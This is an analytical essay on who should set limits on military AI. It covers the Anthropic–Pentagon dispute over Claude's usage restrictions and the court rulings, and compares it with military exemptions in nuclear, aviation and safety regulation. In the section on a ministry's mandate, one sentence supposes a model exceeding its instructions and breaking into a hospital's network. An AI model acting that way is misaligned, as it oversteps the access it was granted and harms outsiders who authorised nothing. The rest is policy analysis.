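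In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

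The Pentagon wanted the law, rather than a supplier's terms, to set the limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

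Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

#### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that the Pentagon would have to rely on a black box that a hostile company could disable or alter during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations, questioned the use of its technology during active operations, and grown hostile in the press.

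Michael later explained the complaint about approvals. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander would have good reason to worry, because an exception that depends on a phone call gives the supplier a part in the operation.

Other complaints look weaker on the evidence before Lin. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

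#### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, which sent Anthropic to two courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Wording at issue | Risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Risk of sabotage or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
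| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Does Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Constitutional claims | Unlawful retaliation for speech; no proper hearing | No constitutional limit crossed |

The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, but found the wider penalties illegal, including the ban on contractors doing business with the company.

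The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges questioned at the May hearing whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth.

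Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling depended largely on the meaning of two verbs. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to grant it. Neither verb requires a bad motive under these definitions, so the judges looked at what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception and that a contractor that openly enforces its contract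 isn't one.

Both readings have some basis. A commander who loses a tool in the middle of an operation faces the same problem whether the supplier sabotaged it or withdrew it on principle. But unlike a saboteur, a supplier that states its terms before the sale gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere.

#### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because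 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No ruling on the petition had been reported by early December.

For now, the September decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. A later win for Anthropic might not change much in practice. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was close to finishing its move to other suppliers. The June memorandum applies beyond this dispute. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI, and it bars vendors from shutting off systems in use.

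### A company, the executive, a court or a legislature

Anthropic's one good qualification for setting limits was its knowledge of the model. If a manufacturer knows that a parachute fails above a certain weight, it should say so, and it may refuse to sell the parachute for heavier loads. The limit on autonomous warfare fits this description quite well. The limit on surveillance is different because Amodei objected partly that the law is out of date, and he wasn't elected to update it, though many people may agree with him.

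A company's limit also covers only its own product, and Hegseth went to other vendors. The charge that a company has a "veto" over the armed forces therefore seems exaggerated, at least while the Pentagon has other suppliers. A supplier's refusal is also a poor way to protect the public, since the use goes ahead with another company's model. A private company can legitimately decline to sell, but it would be much harder to defend a company deciding during a mission whether an army may proceed. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits, but Michael's account of the December meeting suggests how such limits could turn into control over operations.

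The executive has the democratic mandate that a company lacks. "All lawful uses" also leaves Congress free to make a use unlawful, so it isn't a demand for unlimited power. But when a use is secret, the executive's own lawyers usually decide whether it is lawful, and Deeks's double black box makes it hard for anyone else to check their reading. Horowitz approves of the memorandum's emphasis on the chain of command, but he says such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to do so. The threat to treat Anthropic as either a security risk or an essential supplier, depending on its answer, probably reduced that trust.

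Both courts decided whether the government had lawfully penalised a company for its terms, not whether Claude should steer weapons or watch Americans. Courts are suited to the first kind of question. A judge can strike down a penalty or enforce a statute, but has no good way to write a rule on how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. Courts are also slow. The Pentagon had nearly replaced Claude before the appeals court ruled.

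Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the dispute left open who has the authority to draw the line. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz, he argues that Congress does, and that defence and intelligence legislation should include the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised rules on autonomous weapons and money for independent evaluation. A statute would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary, and legislators would have to defend it in public. It would also answer the Pentagon's objection to taking orders from a company.

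A legislature seems to have the best claim to set general limits on military AI, but it may not set them well. Congress could go years without passing a law, or pass a ban that a new model makes obsolete. It may also lack the technical knowledge that made Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons worth hearing. Legislators can get that knowledge from companies and testers without letting them decide. If Congress considers a use and permits it, Anthropic could still refuse to supply its models for that use, but it would be harder to argue that the public had no say.

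### What a ministry's mandate covers

Both of Anthropic's limits concerned how the Pentagon would use a model. A mandate to defend the country plausibly covers such choices, within the law, but less obviously covers dangers that don't come from any choice about use.

If an officer uses the ministry's Model B to plan an attack, the officer acts under orders, and the minister can answer for them. If spies copy the weights and pass them to a group that wants to make a pathogen, nobody in the chain of command authorised what follows, and the victims may live in countries that had no part in the army's plans. Much the same is true if the model goes beyond its instructions and breaks into a hospital's network. The ministry's authority comes from voters who delegated certain decisions to it. That delegation can explain why an order is legitimate, but it does little to explain why outsiders should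 accept the consequences of something nobody ordered.

Ordinary software has already caused harm in this way. EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency tool, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Hackers published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England. American voters could in theory have punished their government for losing the tool, but English patients had no vote in US elections.

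Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government is better off holding a model's weights itself, because no supplier can then withdraw the capability. That would solve the problem Hegseth complained of, but it would also make the government responsible for guarding the weights. If someone stole a copy, neither the government nor a supplier could withdraw it.

The EternalBlue case also shows where the distinction between use and external danger blurs. The flaw was worth keeping secret because it was useful for spying, so the danger to hospitals began with a decision about a mission. A ministry that trains Model B to write exploits would make a similar trade-off. Protecting the weights can also affect operations. Keeping them in two guarded data centres makes theft harder, but it leaves a warship without the model when its satellite link fails. Deciding whether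 a model acted outside its instructions requires knowing them, and they may be secret.

A defence ministry would reply that protecting secrets from foreign spies is already part of its job, that it probably has more practice at this than most technology companies, and that every outside inspector is another person a spy could recruit. It would add that nearly everything an army does puts outsiders at some risk, from storing ammunition near a town to misjudging a crisis, so a rule that gave civilians control wherever outsiders might suffer would leave the ministry in control of very little. A domestic regulator also wouldn't represent foreign victims any better than the ministry does, since those victims can't vote for either.

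This is a strong argument against a civilian veto but a weaker one against a duty to test the model and protect it to a set standard. Ammunition explodes once, in one place, while anyone who obtains the weights can copy them without limit. Foreign victims would have no vote either way, but a check by someone who didn't order the model and doesn't need it for a mission would give them some protection. The risk from spies is a reason to use few inspectors and to vet them. A ministry can reasonably insist on deciding which ships carry Model B, but that is little reason for it to be the only judge of whether the weights are safe on board.

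## Military exemptions in nuclear regulation

American nuclear weapons builders and the US Navy have been the main judges of their own nuclear safety since the technology's early years. Their record is useful but mixed evidence of what happens when an organisation polices a dangerous technology that it needs.

### Who regulates what in the United States

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had made weapons and both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and it can fine a power company or shut its reactor down. The weapons plants ended up in the Department of Energy, which needs no NRC licence for them. The Atomic Energy Act calls the energy secretary the plants' "operator and regulator" (quoted in Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026).

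The reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers come under Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department that approves their design and oversees the crews who run them.

This is an exemption by purpose, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the material is. American power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while the Navy's reactors use weapons-grade uranium.

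### Two records of self-regulation

The Navy has run reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years. It reports no reactor accident in that time, and no release of radioactivity with a significant effect on the public or the environment. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, but attributes neither loss to a reactor accident.

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme until 1982 and made one office responsible for a reactor from design to disposal. An executive order then preserved this arrangement and gave the director an eight-year term, long enough to face the results of most decisions. The programme also sent reactor designs to outside reviewers at the NRC and its advisory committee of reactor experts, who could give advice but not refuse a licence. In 1991 GAO told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies in safety practices at the programme's laboratories and training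 sites. Most of the data still comes from the Navy, but a serious radioactive release near a port would have been hard to hide for seventy years.

The weapons plants did much worse. Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for warheads from 1952 to 1989. It had major plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969, and leaking drums contaminated soil that the wind carried off the site. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Its contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, while the clean-up cost roughly $7 billion. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* describes decades of contamination at other sites, from Washington state to South Carolina. Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) blames the government for shielding the plants from independent oversight in order to maximise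 production.

Both organisations were secret and largely regulated themselves, so self-regulation alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that submarine crews live close to the reactor, and the Navy loses the ship if the reactor fails. At Rocky Flats, much of the harm fell on workers and neighbours, while managers had production targets to meet. Concentrating responsibility in one office probably helped the Navy too. The Navy also had an easier job, because keeping fuel sealed inside a few similar reactors is simpler than machining plutonium, which is toxic and can catch fire. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

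### A board that can recommend but not order

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), accidents at civilian reactors such as Chernobyl had made legislators doubt that the Energy Department could keep its weapons plants safe without outside oversight. The Board is independent of the department and has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent. About 110 staff help it oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and resident inspectors work at five of those sites.

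The Board can publish recommendations but can't make rules, impose fines or stop work. The energy secretary has to answer the recommendations in writing, and Congress hears about any problems that remain. In its most recent recommendation, from January 2024, the Board found that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed some possible accidents with radioactive cargo, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. The secretary can also reject a recommendation, as the department did with a 2019 one on the safety of tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site. The Board then settled for requesting annual progress reports.

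When Congress created an overseer for military nuclear activities, it kept naval reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives and the safety of nuclear weapons outside the overseer's remit.

#### The fight over access

The Atomic Energy Act entitles the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary of energy may turn away a person who lacks a security clearance or has no need for the access. In 2018 the Department of Energy tried to give itself more control by issuing an order. Congress amended the law for 2020 to strengthen the Board's rights, and in 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum on cooperation. This seems to have worked for a while. In July 2025 the Board told Congress that it had no denials of information to report for the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities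 Safety Board, 2025).

On 10 March 2026, two senior department officials, including Sosson, sent field managers a memo that reopened the dispute. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) responded in April with a letter to the energy secretary and attached the memo.

| Point in dispute | The department's memo | The Board's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what falls within the Board's remit | Field staff must withhold anything they think may fall outside it and refer the request to headquarters | The law grants the access that the Board itself considers necessary |
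| Draft safety rules | The Board may review only rules already in force | In 2020 Congress barred the Board from publishing deliberative material, which assumes that it can see such material |
| Information about weapons | The Board's functions exclude weapon safety | The next sentence of the law gives it any weapons information that its work requires |

The Board has the stronger case on the wording for all three points, especially the last, because the memo omits the sentence that answers it. The department reasonably worries that officials may write less frankly if outsiders read their drafts, and that an advisory body can slowly expand its remit. But it raised the same objections in 2018, and Congress rejected them.

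The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees plant safety, but weapon safety is exempt. A stalled review at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, shows why the two are hard to separate. The Board's staff wanted to examine the plant's electrical testers, since a faulty one could send stray energy into a nuclear explosive. The Department of Energy stopped cooperating while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction, because the testers plausibly concern both weapon safety and plant safety.

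In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the Department of Energy had explicitly denied its requests eight times in six months, and called its problems with access the most significant in its history. The department withheld, among other things, schedules for high-hazard plutonium experiments in Nevada and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex. It sent some Nevada reports but blacked out everything about non-defence or non-nuclear facilities. The Board objects that these redactions also hide information it needs about the facilities it oversees.

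#### One member out of five

The Board lost its quorum of three in January 2025. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the acting chairman's term ended in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. GAO explains that after a year without a quorum, the Board can offer only non-binding advice, and Board officials say it can't issue recommendations or hold hearings. The secretary was always free to reject a recommendation but had to answer it publicly.

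The 2020 law that strengthened the Board's access is part of the cause. It also stopped most members from staying on after their terms, because the members at the time had been feuding. Nominations and confirmations can take more than a year, so seats now become vacant faster than presidents and senators fill them.

Money doesn't seem to be the problem. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* notes that the White House asked for $45 million for the Board in fiscal 2027, up from $42 million, though President Trump had announced no plans to nominate anyone. The Board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on a review of sensitive material, so the public has also lost much of its information about the plants.

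This coincides with faster weapons production and looser rules. In August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. The department describes the project as a move from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. In a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators worried about weaker protections asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

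Civilian regulation is changing too, which complicates the contrast between a strict regulator and a lax military. According to a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) to the NRC's chairman, 47 regulations are under revision. The NRC has proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and the Board has asked the Energy Department for a memo about removing the same principle from the department's rules.

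### The Euratom Treaty and military reactors

In Europe, a court settled the scope of the exemption in a dispute over Jason, a very small (10-kilowatt) training reactor that the Royal Navy ran at its college in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996. The European Commission wanted data on the disposal of waste from dismantling the reactor, under Article 37 of the 1957 Euratom Treaty on nuclear energy, which lets the Commission check whether one member state's waste could contaminate another. Britain refused because the reactor was military.

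In Case C-61/03, summarised in InforMEA's *Commission of the European Communities, applicant, v. United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005), the Commission argued that protection from radiation was an indivisible objective that had to cover every source of danger. The Court of Justice didn't dispute that military waste could be dangerous. But it noted that the same governments had signed the European Economic Community's treaty on the same day as the Euratom Treaty, and had included exceptions to protect their defence interests. The Euratom Treaty had no general exception of this kind. The Court inferred that the governments had never meant it to cover military activities, and dismissed the case.

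The Court's adviser, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, had recommended a narrower exemption. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he would have required governments to disclose the data unless disclosure compromised essential security interests. Someone would then have had to examine each refusal, whereas under the Court's rule the inquiry ends once a reactor counts as military. The judges left open the possibility of EU rules on military hazards under a different treaty power.

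The next case involved more people and a working reactor, aboard the British nuclear submarine HMS Tireless, which reached Gibraltar in May 2000 with a crack in the reactor's cooling circuit. Verdú Baeza (2006) recounts in *TJCE* that the Navy reclassified the port as suitable for nuclear repairs only after the submarine had docked. British rules at the time called for a ten-kilometre protection zone, but most people within that distance lived in Spain, where the emergency plan didn't apply. The Commission sued Britain for failing to inform the population in advance, and lost in 2006 for the same reason as in the previous case.

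C-61/03 is weaker support for the developer of Model B than it first appears. In that case the Court read the Euratom Treaty as excluding defence entirely, although the Treaty had no general exception for defence interests, and its preamble emphasises peaceful uses. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models also has no defence exemption, but the Act has one elsewhere, which its drafters limited to systems, so the omission of models looks more like a choice. The developer could still cite the judgment as a sign that the Court will infer a wide exemption from very little text when defence is involved.

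A civilian regulator can still oversee military work that is exempt from European law. According to a case report in Estates Gazette, Britain's Environment Agency controlled the disposal of radioactive waste from two atomic weapons sites under national law, even though all the work there was for defence. Civilian officials in Britain could see data that officials in Brussels could not.

### Safeguards and paragraph 14

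International safeguards are meant to detect whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to make a bomb. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors track material by type and quantity. The IAEA's benchmark is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

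This works much like a capability threshold. A university with a research reactor may have no interest in weapons, but it still has to account for its uranium. Inspectors check a plant's books with a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 104.2, then 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for, well below a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms. The method gets less sensitive as plants get bigger. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

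The regime has its own military exemption. The treaty forbids these states to make nuclear explosives, but it doesn't forbid them to put a reactor in a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, on several conditions:

- The state tells the IAEA about the activity, confirms that it breaks no promise to use the material only peacefully, and undertakes not to make explosives with it.
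- The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
- Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting, but the agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. This purpose-based exemption is more careful than those in most AI laws because it requires notice, records the amount of exempt material and specifies when safeguards apply again. Its weakness is that, while the material is exempt, inspectors may know how much uranium a navy has but be unable to check what the navy is doing with it.

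### Australia's submarines

No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia and the IAEA began negotiating an arrangement in 2023. Australia plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and then build its own to a British design. Each submarine will carry more than a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium.

Critics worry more about the precedent than about Australia itself. A state that wanted a bomb could announce a submarine programme, withdraw highly enriched uranium from safeguards and gain time before anyone noticed. Australia replies that it will receive the fuel in welded reactor units that never need refuelling, and that it won't enrich or reprocess uranium for the programme. To get at the uranium, it would have to wreck a submarine and then process the fuel in a plant it doesn't have. This is a good answer for Australia, but it wouldn't hold for a country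 that made its own fuel, so the precedent will depend a lot on how strict the final arrangement is.

Australia passed the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act in 2024 to deal with accidents, which safeguards don't cover. The law created a separate regulator for the submarines' reactors, and the regulator began work in late 2025. Defence bodies and contractors need a licence from the regulator for activities such as building a submarine or disposing of its radioactive waste, and working without one is an offence. Australia's civilian radiation regulator continues to license the government's other nuclear facilities.

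Australia's new regulator is separate from the armed forces and the defence department, and it can refuse a licence. But it answers to the defence minister, who is also responsible for getting the submarines into service, so it might hesitate to make a decision that would embarrass the minister. It is too new to have shown whether its power to refuse licences matters more than its reporting to the minister. The American Safety Board, by contrast, is outside the department it monitors but cannot order it to do anything.

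### From nuclear material to model weights

The contrast between the submarines and Rocky Flats probably applies directly to AI. A defence ministry will suffer if Model B gives its officers bad advice, so, like submariners with their reactors, it has reason to make the model reliable. If thieves copy the weights, most of the victims may be outsiders, as they were around Denver, so self-regulation deserves less trust when it comes to preventing theft.

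A right to information is of little use if the body under review decides what the right covers and nobody can promptly overrule it. An AI board modeled on the Safety Board would also face the Pantex problem, and constantly, because the same weights can be both an ordinary commercial model and part of a secret weapon system. A ministry that redacted everything about the weapon might also remove information the board needed about the model.

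Paragraph 14 is more hopeful because it separates knowing that something exists from knowing what the military does with it. A ministry could tell a regulator that it had taken a copy of Model A, supply the hash of the weights, and agree to new tests if the copy returned to civilian use, all without revealing a target or a plan.

The accounting behind safeguards transfers much less well to AI models, because it relies on theft reducing the stock. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium leaves the stock 25 kilograms short, but copying Model B leaves the original in place, so the balance shows nothing missing. Weights also give off no radiation to detect. A regulator would therefore learn only about the copies that the ministry knew of, even from an honest declaration.

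Re-entry is also harder for models than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh and analyse uranium that a navy returns, but a fine-tuned model may come back with new abilities that only fresh tests would reveal, and the ministry can keep a copy. Compute thresholds also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous as it was in the 1970s, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below a compute threshold that California had adopted only a year earlier.

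Hardware is the closest thing in AI to fissile material. Advanced chips are physical, expensive and made by a few companies, so inspectors could count them and look for large undeclared training runs. These inspections might reveal that a ministry was training Model B in secret. They would be much less useful for finding a stolen copy, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

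## Military exemptions in aviation and environmental law

Military aircraft share the sky with airliners, and smoke from military burn pits reaches the people who work beside them, whereas most military reactors run behind fences or at sea. How far a defence exemption can go when civilians are close by has therefore been an issue in aviation and environmental law for decades, and the rules vary a good deal.

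### State aircraft and "due regard"

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3, as reproduced by the legal database PacLII, treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. An aircraft's status depends on its use, as in the EU's AI Act, and lawyers still disagree about cases such as an airliner that an army charters to carry troops.

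The Chicago Convention's exclusion of state aircraft leaves two duties in place. A state aircraft needs permission to fly over another country or land there, and governments that write rules for their own state aircraft must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". The due-regard clause is well designed because it addresses the danger to outsiders without restricting the mission itself. But the treaty doesn't define due regard, and no international inspector checks compliance. Governments agreed on a firmer duty only after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. Under Article 3 bis, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

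The EU's main aviation safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), has a similar exclusion. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the regulation doesn't apply to aircraft "while carrying out" military, police, firefighting and similar work. Governments must still ensure that such flights are carried out with due regard to the regulation's safety objectives. The regulation also excludes military-run airfields, but if one is open to the public, the state must ensure that it is about as safe as the civil rules would make it.

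National law is supposed to cover the excluded flights but doesn't always. *State Aircraft*, a page from Croatia's civil aviation regulator (CCAA), describes national maintenance rules for aircraft that EU law would cover if they weren't on state duties. It reports no regulation for other aircraft on state duties.

A government can also bring military flying back under the civil rules. EASA's *Opt-In Article 2(6)* explains that a state may apply the EU's sections on airworthiness, crew, operations or unmanned aircraft, in any combination, to some or all of these activities if it thinks the rules can work there. Those sections then replace the national rules on the same subjects. One practical reason to do this is that, according to EASA's *FAQ n.70137*, other member states recognise the resulting certificates, which makes the aircraft easier to move around Europe and more valuable to sell.

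Civil and military authorities divided the work of assessing the Airbus A400M, a military transport, before this option existed. EASA certified it as an aircraft in 2013, while military authorities assessed functions such as dropping parachutists. EASA could judge whether the wings and engines were sound without knowing where an air force planned to fly it.

### The Nimrod and a regulator inside the ministry

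On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod was a surveillance aircraft developed from the Comet, a civilian airliner, and the Ministry of Defence was responsible for judging whether it was safe to fly.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led by the government-appointed barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over about twenty years, as each change to the aircraft made the earlier ones more dangerous. Engineers fitted the duct around 1969. Around 1979 they added a cooling system that kept the duct hot for long periods, and around 1989 they installed permanent refuelling equipment.

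The ministry had a good chance to notice this between 2001 and 2005, when it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the contractor, did most of the work, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and that it hadn't made this clear to the ministry. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so the safety case became paperwork to support that assumption. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which the ministry had put budgets ahead of airworthiness.

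The Nimrod case complicates the argument that armed forces will test their own equipment properly because their people depend on it. The RAF had good reason to want a safe aircraft, since its crews bore the risk. But the officials who managed the safety case didn't fly on the Nimrod, and they also had to find savings.

At the inquest in 2008, the civilian coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that the Nimrod had never been airworthy. He had no power over the fleet but called on the ministry to ground it. Ministers refused, saying that new precautions had made the aircraft safe.

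Haddon-Cave recommended a separate regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft and audits the units that operate them. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also includes the armed forces' accident investigators. The regulator is separate from the commands that fly the aircraft, but it is still part of the ministry, which needs those aircraft. This arrangement therefore protects safety from pressure on a project's budget better than from the ministry's own priorities.

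### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. Because one of the aircraft was civilian, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated.

#### An exception for sensitive missions

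Much of the early attention went to ADS-B, a system with two halves. "Out" transmits an aircraft's position, altitude and speed about once a second, as KTVZ explains, and "In" shows pilots the aircraft around them. Since January 2020, aircraft in the busiest American airspace have had to transmit. But Congress had already barred the transport department from requiring the equipment on military aircraft, according to NBAA (2019), a business aviation association. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, then added another exception. Its *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) let federal, state and local government bodies stop transmitting during sensitive operations.

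The exception looks fairly narrow as written, but the FAA applied it more loosely. Under the text on omb.report, an aircraft may fly without transmitting only if the FAA authorises it, the aircraft is on a sensitive mission for defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement, and transmitting would compromise the mission's security or create a safety risk. Aviation Today (2019) reported that the FAA took requests from whole agencies to avoid approving each mission separately. It had considered making agencies petition for exemptions, but they would have had to apply at least 120 days ahead. Encrypting the signal was not an option because no system for doing so existed.

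The Black Hawk was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight with night-vision goggles. The defence department nonetheless classed the flight path as sensitive because of its route and landing sites, so the helicopter didn't have to transmit. AIN (2025) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell noted in a letter that the FAA had cautioned against using the exception routinely.

#### What the investigators found

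The helicopter's missing ADS-B signal did not contribute to the crash. Radar was tracking the helicopter anyway, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a signal, according to the investigators' full analysis, which Homendy (2026) gave Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

The NTSB listed the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route properly or act on recommendations, and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have had about 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing aircraft. The two aircraft in the accident collided at about 278 feet.

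The FAA, the civilian regulator, had years of warnings and the authority to act on them, but it left the route in place. The radar data it had from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 encounters in which helicopters on two of the area's routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. After a near miss in 2013, a group of its own tower controllers proposed moving or removing the section of the route near the airport, but FAA managers didn't adopt the idea.

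The Army had no programme for analysing flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know that its crews often flew above the route's altitude limit. It didn't take part in the information-sharing system that airlines use. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Until shortly before the crash, one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and spent only half the time on flight safety. Some of this broke the defence department's own requirements. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says investigators also faulted the Army's oversight of altimeter errors. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army.

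The exemption seems to have made the airspace harder to understand, although it didn't cause this crash. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew apparently switched the transponder to the mode that should have transmitted the helicopter's position, against Army procedure. It transmitted nothing because the settings were wrong, and investigators found no ADS-B data from the helicopter since technicians had installed the transponder in April 2023. When an aircraft is usually allowed not to transmit, people have little reason to check whether its transmitter works. Homendy also notes that investigators have more trouble tracing the aircraft involved in an old near miss if it wasn't transmitting. The exemption thus removed some of the evidence that might have shown the Army how often its helicopters were setting off airliners' collision alarms.

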